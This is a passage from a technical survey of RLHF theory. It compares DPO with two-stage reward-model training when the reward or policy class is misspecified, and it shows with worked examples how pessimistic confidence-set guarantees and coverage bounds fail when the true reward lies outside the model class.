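One example explains the two middle rows. Suppose A and B have true reward 1 and C has 0, but C's features lie halfway between those of A and B. A linear reward must then score C halfway between A and B. Since annotators are evenly split between A and B and prefer each of them equally to C, the best linear fit gives all three the same reward. If the policy has the same restriction, DPO stays at the uniform reference policy, whose value is 0.67. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model can instead move almost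 all probability to A or to B, which at $\beta=0.1$ yields about 0.89 after the penalty. If only the reward model is restricted, two-stage training optimizes a constant reward and stays at the reference policy, while DPO finds the best policy. AuxDPO would not help when the policy is restricted, because all of $r^*=(1,1,0)$ satisfies its null-space condition, so the auxiliary variables can absorb the entire reward.

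When both classes are too small and differ, the proofs show that either two-stage training or DPO can do better. This rules out a general theorem favoring one method, but it doesn't show which is likely to do better in practice. In one construction, adding a reward to the reward model's class makes two-stage training worse than DPO, but the two policies differ in value by only about 0.000005.

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training, as online DPO does, can help. Shi and colleagues give an example in which A, B and C have true rewards 24, 12 and 0, the reward and policy classes share the halfway restriction, and the fitted gap between A and B cannot exceed 4. When all pairs are equally common, DPO and two-stage training stop at a gap of about 1.5, because a wider gap would make the model more wrong about B and C. The resulting policy has an average true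 reward of about 15.8. As online DPO makes A more common, comparisons of B with C become rare and the gap grows to its limit of 4, which raises the average true reward to about 21.0. But online DPO does not always help. With true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, it ends at the same flat solution as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose.

Shi and colleagues explain this pattern by asking which reward in a class would lead to the best policy. When the policy class can express every reward in the reward class, improving the policy amounts to reducing the squared error in reward differences on pairs drawn from the policy itself. Maximum likelihood instead reduces the error in preference probabilities on pairs drawn from $\mu$. The two criteria agree if some reward in the class makes both errors zero, but generally not otherwise. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, with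 balanced data and $\beta=1$, maximum likelihood gives $t\approx-0.43$, while the reward that leads to the best policy has $t\approx-1.0$.

To test the predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, a gap between the methods remained, and the researchers attribute it to a particularly weak reward model. The experiments used three random seeds and a model that was small by 2025 standards, so they support the direction of the effects but provide little evidence about their size in larger systems.

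### Do large neural networks escape the problem?

A language model with a few billion parameters cannot represent every reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many for the model to assign each an arbitrary score. This does not show that the model cannot represent $r^*$, because $r^*$ is presumably far from arbitrary. For example, a short program can compute a reward for correct arithmetic, even though that reward covers infinitely many sums.

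A large network usually has more than enough capacity to fit the compared responses. If the gradients for 680,000 responses are linearly independent, then to a first approximation a small change in the parameters can produce any set of scores for them. A lack of capacity would then not show up in the training data. But early stopping and other restraints that keep a network from fitting annotators' random errors also limit training to a smaller class of rewards than the architecture allows. Gopalan and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the share of the network they trained, with diminishing returns beyond 75%. This suggests that capacity matters most when developers train only a small part of a model to save money. Reward models have also often been smaller than the policies they train. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175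 billion.

Shi and colleagues argue that in realistic settings the policy class is more likely to be too small than the reward class. A reward model scores a complete response, whereas a policy generates one token at a time, and each token's probability must account for what will follow. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model reaches a correct answer 90% of the time after opening with "First" and 10% of the time after opening with "Clearly". A reward model only has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. With a small $\beta$, the best policy must also raise the odds of "First" over "Clearly" about ninefold, so it has to encode how the reference model tends to continue each opening. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, which DPO has to learn.

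This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, while the corresponding policy depends on all of them. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of the fitted reward differences is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for a reward model that favours sparse solutions, and at least of order $d/n$ for the policy. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.14 and 1 when $d=4{,}096$, $k=10$ and $n=4{,}096$. The advantage depends on the sample size, because $d/n$ falls faster and becomes the smaller bound beyond about 200,000 comparisons. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as data became scarcer.

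Capacity also does not determine which of many well-fitting rewards a network learns. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares reward models that put a linear output layer on a language model's internal features with the implicit reward models that DPO uses. The two can share a language model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The latter still tend to generalize worse, especially to data unlike the training data. Razin and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

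A larger network may therefore make realizability more plausible without making the fitted reward more trustworthy. If its reward class contains $r^*$, it probably also contains many rewards that agree with $r^*$ on every compared pair but disagree elsewhere. In the earlier example, a network could represent both correctness and length. If the longer answer were the correct one in every compared pair, the comparisons could not show whether annotators cared about correctness or length, and the fitted reward would depend on which feature the network learns more easily.

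## What a pessimistic guarantee certifies when the model is wrong

Pessimism protects against estimation error because a policy scores well only if its value is high under every reward that fits the data. The usual guarantee assumes that the true reward is among those rewards.

### The pessimistic method

Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy, such as the reference policy, and let

$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\,r(x,y)\big]$$

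be the gain of $\pi$ over the baseline according to the reward $r$. The confidence set $\mathcal R_n$ consists of the rewards in the class whose total log-likelihood on the $n$ comparisons is within a chosen slack $\zeta$ of the maximum. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ is the one with the largest worst-case gain,

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\,\underline G(\pi),\qquad \underline G(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R_n}G_r(\pi).$$

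Suppose only two rewards remain in the set. Under one of them answer A gains 5 and answer B gains 1, and under the other A loses 2 and B gains 0.5. The worst-case gains are $-2$ for A and 0.5 for B, so the method picks B, even though A gains more on average.

The method uses gains over a baseline because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work with linear rewards and use an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat\eta$ as the confidence set. The worst case then has a simple formula,

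$$\underline G(\pi)=\hat\eta^\top\bar\phi_\pi-w\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi}.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature difference between the policy's responses and the baseline's, $\Sigma_n$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top$ over the compared pairs, and $w$ is the radius of the ellipsoid. The penalty is large when a policy differs from the baseline in directions in which the compared pairs hardly differ. If $\Sigma_n$ is invertible, the pessimistic policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

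$$G_{r^*}(\pi^*)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\bar\phi_{\pi^*}^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\bar\phi_{\pi^*}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward, $d$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the class allows. If these differences can reach 4, $\gamma$ is about 0.018 and $1/\gamma$ about 57.

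Maximizing the fitted reward directly has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the direct method loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developers collect. In the same problem, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A response that appears in very few comparisons can win them by luck and receive the highest fitted reward, but the pessimistic method penalizes it for the lack of data. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the bound's dependence on $d$, $n$ and the coverage term by more than a constant factor.

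Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to general reward classes, including neural networks. They use the likelihood-based set $\mathcal R_n$ with a slack proportional to $\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ measures the size of the class by counting how many functions approximate all its predictions to within $1/n$. For linear rewards, $\log N$ is about $d\log n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their policy satisfies

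$$G_{r^*}(\pi)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c\,C_\pi}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a target policy $\pi$ chosen in advance, where the coefficient $C_\pi$ measures how well the data cover that policy. In the linear case this matches the earlier bound up to logarithmic factors.

The general method is hard to carry out exactly because it requires minimizing over all well-fitting rewards for every candidate policy. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty on the loss, and alternating between gradient steps that improve the policy and steps that make the reward less favourable to it.

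### The proof when the class contains the true reward

Suppose that $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal R_n$. A minimum over the set cannot exceed the gain under any one member, so

$$\underline G(\hat\pi)\le G_{r^*}(\hat\pi).$$

The pessimistic policy has the largest worst-case gain, so $\underline G(\hat\pi)\ge\underline G(\pi)$ for every other policy $\pi$. Let $r_\pi$ be the reward in the set that is least favourable to $\pi$. Then

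$$G_{r^*}(\pi)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;G_{r^*}(\pi)-\underline G(\pi)\;=\;G_{r^*}(\pi)-G_{r_\pi}(\pi).$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on $\hat\pi$. It measures how much two rewards that both fit the data disagree about the target policy. Let $\|r-r'\|_\mu$ be the root-mean-square gap between the reward differences that $r$ and $r'$ assign to compared pairs. By this measure, every reward in the set is within a constant times $\tfrac1\gamma\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/n}$ of $r^*$. The coefficient $C_\pi$ is the largest possible ratio of $G_{r^*}(\pi)-G_r(\pi)$ to $\|r^*-r\|_\mu$, and multiplying $C_\pi$ by this maximum distance gives the bound.

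Choosing the baseline as the target gives a second guarantee, which is more valuable to a cautious developer. The baseline's gain over itself is zero under every reward, so the right-hand side is zero and $G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\ge0$. With high probability, the pessimistic policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

It remains to show that $r^*$ belongs to the set. For one comparison and a fixed reward $r$, consider the probability that $r$ gives to the observed choice, divided by the actual probability of that choice. The average of this ratio is

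$$p^*\cdot\frac{q_r}{p^*}+(1-p^*)\cdot\frac{1-q_r}{1-p^*}=1.$$

The product of these ratios over $n$ independent comparisons also averages 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the class contains $N$ rewards, with probability at least $1-\delta$ none of them has a total log-likelihood more than $\log(N/\delta)$ above that of the true reward. The true reward's log-likelihood is then within the slack of the maximum. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the true reward belongs to $\mathcal R_n$ because they assume that it belongs to the class.

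### Where the proof breaks

The likelihood argument assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r^*$, but not that the class contains $r^*$. If the class lacks it, $r^*$ fits the data well enough to qualify for the set but is not among the candidates, so the inequality $\underline G(\hat\pi)\le G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)$ is no longer guaranteed. Without it, neither the near-optimality of $\hat\pi$ nor its advantage over the baseline follows.

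For example, let $\ell$ be the length of a response, in hundreds of words beyond the shortest one available, and let the true reward be $3\ell-\ell^2$. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with this reward and compare responses of lengths 0, 1 and 2, with each pair equally common. The reward class contains only the linear rewards $\eta\ell$. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

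$$\sigma(\eta^\dagger)+\sigma(2\eta^\dagger)=\tfrac12\big[3\,\sigma(2)+\tfrac12\big]\approx1.571,$$

so $\eta^\dagger\approx0.905$. With 10,000 comparisons, the sandwich formula gives a standard error of about 0.018. A confidence set of two standard errors on either side typically runs from 0.869 to 0.940. The table compares the rewards that result, with length 0 as the baseline.

| Length | True reward | Pseudo-true reward | Worst case over the set |
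|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| 4 | −4 | 3.62 | 3.48 |

If the policy can produce any of these lengths, the pessimistic choice is length 4. The guarantee certifies a gain of about 3.5 over the baseline, but the actual result is a loss of 4. This policy is worse than every alternative, including the baseline it should have matched.

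More data raise the worst-case gain of length 4 but do not change the choice. The gain is typically about 2.2 with 100 comparisons, 3.5 with 10,000 and 3.6 with a million. A stricter confidence level would not change the choice either, unless it widened the confidence set enough to include zero. At 10,000 comparisons, zero is about 50 standard errors from the estimate.

The failure can still occur when the class contains every reward. In the earlier 70/30 example, the fitted reward favours option 1 by 0.47, although the average utility difference is $-4.6$. With 10,000 comparisons, the two-standard-error interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.52. The class contains the true difference of $-4.6$, but the likelihood rules it out because the pooled choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model with the average utility as the reward. With option 0 as the baseline, pessimism picks option 1 and certifies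 a gain of 0.43. Adding features would have fixed the length example, but it would not help here because the class already contains every reward.

### What survives for the pseudo-true reward

The inequalities in the proof hold for any member of the confidence set. If the set contains $r^\dagger$, we can put it in place of $r^*$ and obtain

$$G_{r^\dagger}(\pi)-G_{r^\dagger}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;G_{r^\dagger}(\pi)-G_{r_\pi}(\pi).$$

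Judged by $r^\dagger$, the pessimistic policy is then nearly as good as any well-covered policy and at least as good as the baseline. Both claims hold in the length example, where the pseudo-true reward ranks length 4 first and assigns it a gain of 3.62, above the certified lower bound of 3.48.

The guarantee is still useful against estimation error. As in the well-specified case, a response that only a few annotators happened to like will not dominate the policy. But the guarantee does not bound the gap between $r^\dagger$ and $r^*$. In the length example, that gap is 7.6 at length 4, while the confidence interval there is less than 0.3 wide.

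### Whether the set contains the pseudo-true reward

The argument that placed $r^*$ in the set does not carry over to $r^\dagger$. It used the fact that likelihood ratios against the actual probabilities average exactly 1. With $r^\dagger$ in the denominator, the average for one comparison is

$$\mathbb E_\mu\Big[p^*\frac{q_r}{q_{r^\dagger}}+(1-p^*)\frac{1-q_r}{1-q_{r^\dagger}}\Big],$$

which can exceed 1. In the earlier example where annotators prefer the longer response 90% of the time at both length differences, the average ratio for $\eta=0.7$ is 1.013. Over 1,000 comparisons it compounds to roughly 400,000, and Markov's inequality then gives no useful bound.

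$r^\dagger$ may still be in the set. For linear rewards and large samples, the shortfall of $r^\dagger$ from the maximum log-likelihood depends on the matrices $V$ and $J$ in the sandwich formula. With a single weight, the shortfall is larger than in a correct model by the factor $V/J$, which is about 1.6 in this example. Multiplying the slack by 1.6 therefore restores the intended confidence level.

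For finite samples, a convex class of bounded rewards allows a different proof. Let $D$ be the amount by which the expected loss of $r$ exceeds that of $r^\dagger$. A straight path from $r^\dagger$ to $r$ stays inside a convex class, so the expected loss cannot fall at the start of the path. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at least $\gamma$ throughout. Together these facts give

$$D\;\ge\;\frac\gamma2\,\|r-r^\dagger\|_\mu^2 .$$

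On any one comparison, the losses of $r$ and $r^\dagger$ differ by at most the gap between their reward differences. The variance of the difference in losses is therefore at most $2D/\gamma$. Over $n$ comparisons, $r$ falls behind $r^\dagger$ by $nD$ on average, with a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{2nD/\gamma}$. If luck favours $r$ by $k$ standard deviations, its lead over $r^\dagger$ is at most

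$$-nD+k\sqrt{\frac{2nD}{\gamma}}\;\le\;\frac{k^2}{2\gamma},$$

whatever $n$ and $D$ are. To cover the whole class at once, $k^2$ must be of order $\log(N/\delta)$. A slack of order $\log(N/\delta)/\gamma$ therefore keeps $r^\dagger$ in the set with high probability. This is larger than the slack for a correct model by a factor of order $1/\gamma$, but every reward in the set is still within order $\tfrac1\gamma\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/n}$ of $r^\dagger$. Convexity thus preserves the usual rate.

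The proof by Zhu and colleagues also relies on the curvature of the logistic loss, but it treats the compared pairs as fixed and uses residuals that average zero for each pair, which is guaranteed only when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, the gradient at $r^\dagger$ averages zero only over random draws of pairs, so the argument above requires that the developers sampled their pairs independently from $\mu$.

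The larger slack would not fix the length example. Two standard errors correspond to a slack of about 2. With a slack of 100 and 10,000 comparisons, the set would extend down to about 0.66, and the pessimistic choice would still be length 4, with a certified gain of 2.6.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class, because the average of two may require a larger network. Without convexity, the inequality between $D$ and the distance from $r^\dagger$ can fail. In the coffee example with only $\eta=1$ and $\eta=-1$ available, both rewards have the same expected loss, so $D=0$ although they disagree about every pair. Each comparison changes the log-likelihood of one relative to the other by plus or minus the difference in spoonfuls. Over $n$ comparisons, the total change has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2n}$, which is 141 for 10,000 comparisons. With a slack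 of 2, both rewards remain in the set in only about 1% of samples. Keeping both requires a slack that grows like $\sqrt n$.

The choice of slack changes the policy. Suppose the baseline is one spoonful, which most people like best. If the set contains both rewards, any change from the baseline loses under one of them, so the pessimistic policy correctly remains one spoonful. If the set contains only one reward, the policy becomes two spoonfuls for everyone or none for everyone, depending on chance.

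In a convex class, a total slack of order $\sqrt n$ makes the set's radius shrink like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons. In a non-convex class, the set may not shrink to a single reward. Even when the model is correct, the curvature argument gives Zhu and colleagues a bound for nonlinear rewards with a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Zhan and colleagues avoid the term by working with likelihoods directly, but their proof only holds if $r^*$ is in the class.

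### Widening the set

Developers who doubt their reward class can enlarge the set to allow for the class's error. This works if the class contains a reward $\tilde r$ whose reward differences are within $\varepsilon$ of those of $r^*$ for every prompt and every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so the divergence between the true probabilities and those of $\tilde r$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$ per comparison. A slack of order $n\varepsilon^2+\log(N/\delta)$ then keeps $\tilde r$ in the set with high probability.

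The broken inequality now holds with a small correction. A gain over the baseline is an average of reward differences, so

$$G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;G_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\underline G(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon .$$

The rest of the proof goes through as before, with a wider set, and gives

$$G_{r^*}(\pi)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{c\,C_\pi}{\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

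The policy is also at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the baseline, which is a useful safeguard when $\varepsilon$ is small. The near-optimality guarantee is weaker. As $n$ grows, its bound levels off at $\varepsilon$ plus a constant times $C_\pi\varepsilon/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, $C_\pi=1$ and reward differences can reach 4, then $C_\pi\varepsilon/\gamma$ is 5.7, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the constant is small. The actual loss may be far smaller, since $1/\gamma$ reflects the least informative comparisons possible in the class.

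In the length example, no member of the class is close to the true reward. The best uniform approximation over lengths 0 to 4 has $\eta=-1$, and its reward differences are wrong by as much as 4. It also fits the data so poorly that, with 10,000 comparisons, the slack would have to be about 7,600 to include it. A slack of about 1,600 includes $\eta=0$, and a slightly larger one makes the worst-case gain negative for every length above 0. The pessimistic choice then stays at length 0, which has a true reward of 0, although lengths 1 and 2 would each earn 2.

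No intermediate slack helps, because the worst-case gain of length $\ell$ is $\ell$ times the lower end of the interval for $\eta$. The method therefore picks length 4 if that end is positive and length 0 if it is negative. Every linear reward has its maximum at one end of the range, so a worst case over such rewards cannot identify an optimum in the middle. The slack needed to prevent the error also grows in proportion to the sample, because the log-likelihood of $\eta=0$ falls a further 0.157 nats below that of $\eta^\dagger$ with each comparison. A slack just large enough at 10,000 comparisons is too small at 20,000.

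Adding $\ell^2$ as a feature works much better. The class then contains the true reward, and lengths 0, 1 and 2 suffice to determine both weights. With 10,000 comparisons, the two-standard-error lower bounds are about 1.9 at lengths 1 and 2, $-0.2$ at length 3 and $-4.5$ at length 4. Pessimism therefore selects length 1 or 2 and certifies a gain of about 1.9, close to the true gain of 2. The larger class slightly increases the uncertainty where the data are informative, but it also corrects the extrapolation to lengths 3 and 4.

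It is hard to know which feature to add or how large $\varepsilon$ is. The reward $3\ell-\ell^2+\tfrac13\ell(\ell-1)(\ell-2)$ agrees with the true reward at lengths 0, 1 and 2 but equals 4 at length 4 instead of $-4$. Both rewards produce the same comparisons at the lengths in the data, so no test on those data can tell them apart. Repeated judgements could show that a linear reward fits badly at those lengths, which would be a good reason for caution, but they could not show how wrong it is at length 4. The developers have to supply $\varepsilon$ from outside knowledge or collect comparisons of longer responses.

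### Recent methods keep the assumption

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary fitted reward and trains it to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is the gain in reward over a reference policy from best-of-$k$ sampling, which draws $k$ responses from a base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The second is the weighted prediction loss on the comparisons. The training thus lowers the rewards of responses that an optimizer would select, as far as fitting the comparisons allows.

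Xu and colleagues' theorem compares the resulting policy with any other best-of-$k$ policy that the data cover, and bounds its shortfall under $r^*$ by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. It assumes that the reward class contains $r^*$, which they describe as a standard assumption in the literature. They take the result as an indication that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model, will not happen when the data cover a good policy, but this inference also depends on that assumption.

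In the length example, with length 0 as the reference, PET would keep $\eta$ positive whenever the weight on the average prediction loss exceeds about 10.5. The weight in the theorem grows like $\sqrt n$ and would be at least in the thousands for 10,000 comparisons. With $\eta$ positive, best-of-64 sampling picks length 4 almost every time if the base model produces lengths 0 to 4 equally often. PET is also meant to make the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy unnecessary, so a developer who dropped the penalty would have no other restraint. Zhu and colleagues cite their analysis as a rationale for such a penalty. The penalty can limit the damage from errors that a confidence set misses, though their theorem does not establish this.

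*OPRIDE* (2026) uses confidence sets around a maximum-likelihood fit to decide which comparisons to collect next. It selects pairs of promising policies whose values are most uncertain and asks for a preference between their outcomes. The length example lacks comparisons of long responses. But all the rewards in that example's confidence set rank length 4 first, so a search for disagreement about which policy is best would find none.

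Other methods replace the confidence set with a measure of how unusual or how uncertain a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) penalizes responses whose internal representations in the reward model lie far from those of responses generated by the model before reinforcement learning, and shows that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in representation space. The reward model is trained to discard information that seems irrelevant to the annotators' preferences. If it discards something that matters for $r^*$, two responses can differ in that respect and still receive the same penalty.

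Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over the reward of each response. An imagined adversary may change this distribution to make the reward lower, but pays a price proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. If the distribution is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the price has the same strength $\beta$ as the penalty on the policy, the pessimistic reward is

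$$m-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The formula links several rules for combining an ensemble of reward models. When $\beta$ is very large, it gives the ensemble's average, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score that any member assigns. Hahami and colleagues caution that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution it is computed from, and that the variance must track the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. The variance of a Bayesian posterior over the linear rewards $\eta\ell$ does not. With 10,000 comparisons, this posterior gives length 4 a mean of 3.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. At $\beta=0.05$ the pessimistic reward is 3.57, and the lowest of ten rewards drawn from the posterior would typically be about 3.5.

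## Coverage and the error that more data does not remove

When the confidence set contains $r^\dagger$, a pessimistic policy is nearly optimal under $r^\dagger$. Its possible loss under $r^*$ depends on where the two rewards differ and how often the policy produces responses there.

### Splitting the regret

Let $\pi$ be a good policy that serves as the comparator, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the developers' method chooses, and let $a=r^*-r^\dagger$. A policy's gain over the baseline is linear in the reward, so

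$$G_{r^*}(\pi)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{G_{r^\dagger}(\pi)-G_{r^\dagger}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regret under }r^\dagger}+\underbrace{G_a(\pi)-G_a(\hat\pi)}_{\text{difference in approximation error}}.$$

The earlier guarantee bounds the regret under $r^\dagger$ by a term that shrinks with more comparisons, but the difference in approximation error between the two policies does not shrink. This difference is zero if $r^\dagger$ overrates both policies equally, and positive if it overrates the chosen policy more.

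In the length example, a linear reward fitted to responses of lengths 0 to 2 leads the method to pick length 4. The regret relative to length 1 is $-2.7$ under $r^\dagger$, because length 4 has a higher reward under $r^\dagger$. The difference in approximation error is 8.7, so the true regret is 6.0.

To bound the approximation error, draw one response from $\pi$ and one from the baseline. Let $w$ be the probability of drawing a given pair this way, divided by its probability under $\mu$. Then $G_a(\pi)$ is the average of $w\,\Delta a$ over $\mu$, where $\Delta a$ is the error in the pair's reward difference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

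$$|G_a(\pi)|\;\le\;\sqrt{K_\pi}\;\|r^*-r^\dagger\|_\mu,\qquad K_\pi=\mathbb E_\mu[w^2].$$

$K_\pi$ measures density-ratio coverage. It is 1 if the policy and the baseline produce pairs exactly as often as the data contain them, and infinite if they produce pairs that the data lack. Applying the bound to both policies gives

$$G_{r^*}(\pi)-G_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[G_{r^\dagger}(\pi)-G_{r^\dagger}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big(\sqrt{K_\pi}+\sqrt{K_{\hat\pi}}\big)\,\|r^*-r^\dagger\|_\mu .$$

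The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ now needs coverage too. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner cannot collect new data. Pessimism achieves this guarantee when the class contains $r^*$. When the class lacks $r^*$, $r^\dagger$ may overrate $\hat\pi$ by as much as $K_{\hat\pi}$ allows. Developers do not know $\hat\pi$ before they optimize, so they need good coverage of every policy the method might choose, a requirement that pessimism was meant to remove.

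### Why feature coverage is not enough

The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues for linear rewards uses feature coverage, $\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi$. The notation is as before, except that $\Sigma$ averages $\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top$ over $\mu$ instead of the sample. Suppose two linear rewards differ by $g=\theta^\top\phi$. Then $\|g\|_\mu^2=\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

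$$|G_g(\pi)|=|\theta^\top\bar\phi_\pi|\;\le\;\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi}\;\|g\|_\mu .$$

This bound can be finite even for responses that nobody compared, because a linear function's values on the data determine its values elsewhere. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that feature coverage improves on density ratios but is specific to linear models.

In the length example, $\Sigma=(1+4+1)/3=2$, so feature coverage at length 4 is $16/2=8$, which looks harmless. The errors of $r^\dagger$ on the three compared pairs are 1.10, 0.19 and $-0.90$, with a root mean square of about 0.83. The table shows the error each kind of coverage would allow, with length 0 as the baseline.

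| Length | Actual error of $r^\dagger$ | Feature coverage | Error it would allow | Density-ratio coverage | Error it allows |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.8 | infinite | no limit |
| 4 | 7.6 | 8 | 2.3 | infinite | no limit |

Feature coverage correctly describes the estimation error. With 10,000 comparisons, the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.018, which gives a standard error of 0.07 at length 4, as the formula predicts. But the approximation error is the curve $2.1\ell-\ell^2$, which no linear reward can express. Its values at lengths 0 to 2 do not limit its value at length 4 in the way the formula assumes. The formula fails even at length 1, which annotators compared.

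Density-ratio coverage makes no assumption about the shape of the error, so it gives valid bounds at lengths 1 and 2 and correctly gives none at lengths 3 and 4, where no comparisons were made.

### Good coverage with a large error

Good coverage limits how much the error grows from the data to the policy, but the error on the data may already be large. Gopalan and colleagues make this point against earlier work that attributed DPO's failures to poor coverage. That work showed that a reward close to $r^*$ on the data can correspond to a policy far from the reference policy, but Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever learn such a reward.

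In the three-response example, the reference policy is uniform. No policy can produce a response more than three times as often as the reference policy does, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3. DPO still performs worse than the reference policy when 83% of comparisons are between responses A and C.

This is consistent with the bounds. With that mix of pairs, $r^\dagger$ gets the reward difference wrong by 0.6 between A and C, 1.8 between A and B, and 2.4 between B and C. The root-mean-square error is about 1.0 on the data and 1.8 when the three pairs are equally common. If the class contained $r^*$, these errors would vanish with unlimited data, and a constant of 3 would be enough.

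The 70/30 example also has good coverage. If the reference policy produces both options equally often, any policy's density ratio is at most 2, yet choosing the option with the higher fitted reward still loses 4.6.

### A penalty that enforces coverage

Developers can keep $K_{\hat\pi}$ small by penalizing it. Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses drawn independently from the reference policy, which also serves as the baseline. Then $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $K_\pi$ is the average density ratio under the policy,

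$$K_\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

The quantity $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square gap between the fitted reward $\hat r$ and $r^*$ on the reference policy's responses, after the best shift for each prompt. For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

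$$\mathbb E_\pi|\hat r-r^*|=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat r-r^*|\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{K_\pi}.$$

Now let $\hat\pi$ maximize $\mathbb E_\pi\hat r-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its average fitted reward is below the comparator's by at most $\tfrac\beta2(K_\pi-K_{\hat\pi})$. Adding the reward errors of the two policies gives

$$\text{true regret}\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{K_\pi}+\tfrac\beta2K_\pi+\Big[\varepsilon\sqrt{K_{\hat\pi}}-\tfrac\beta2K_{\hat\pi}\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{K_\pi}+\tfrac\beta2K_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

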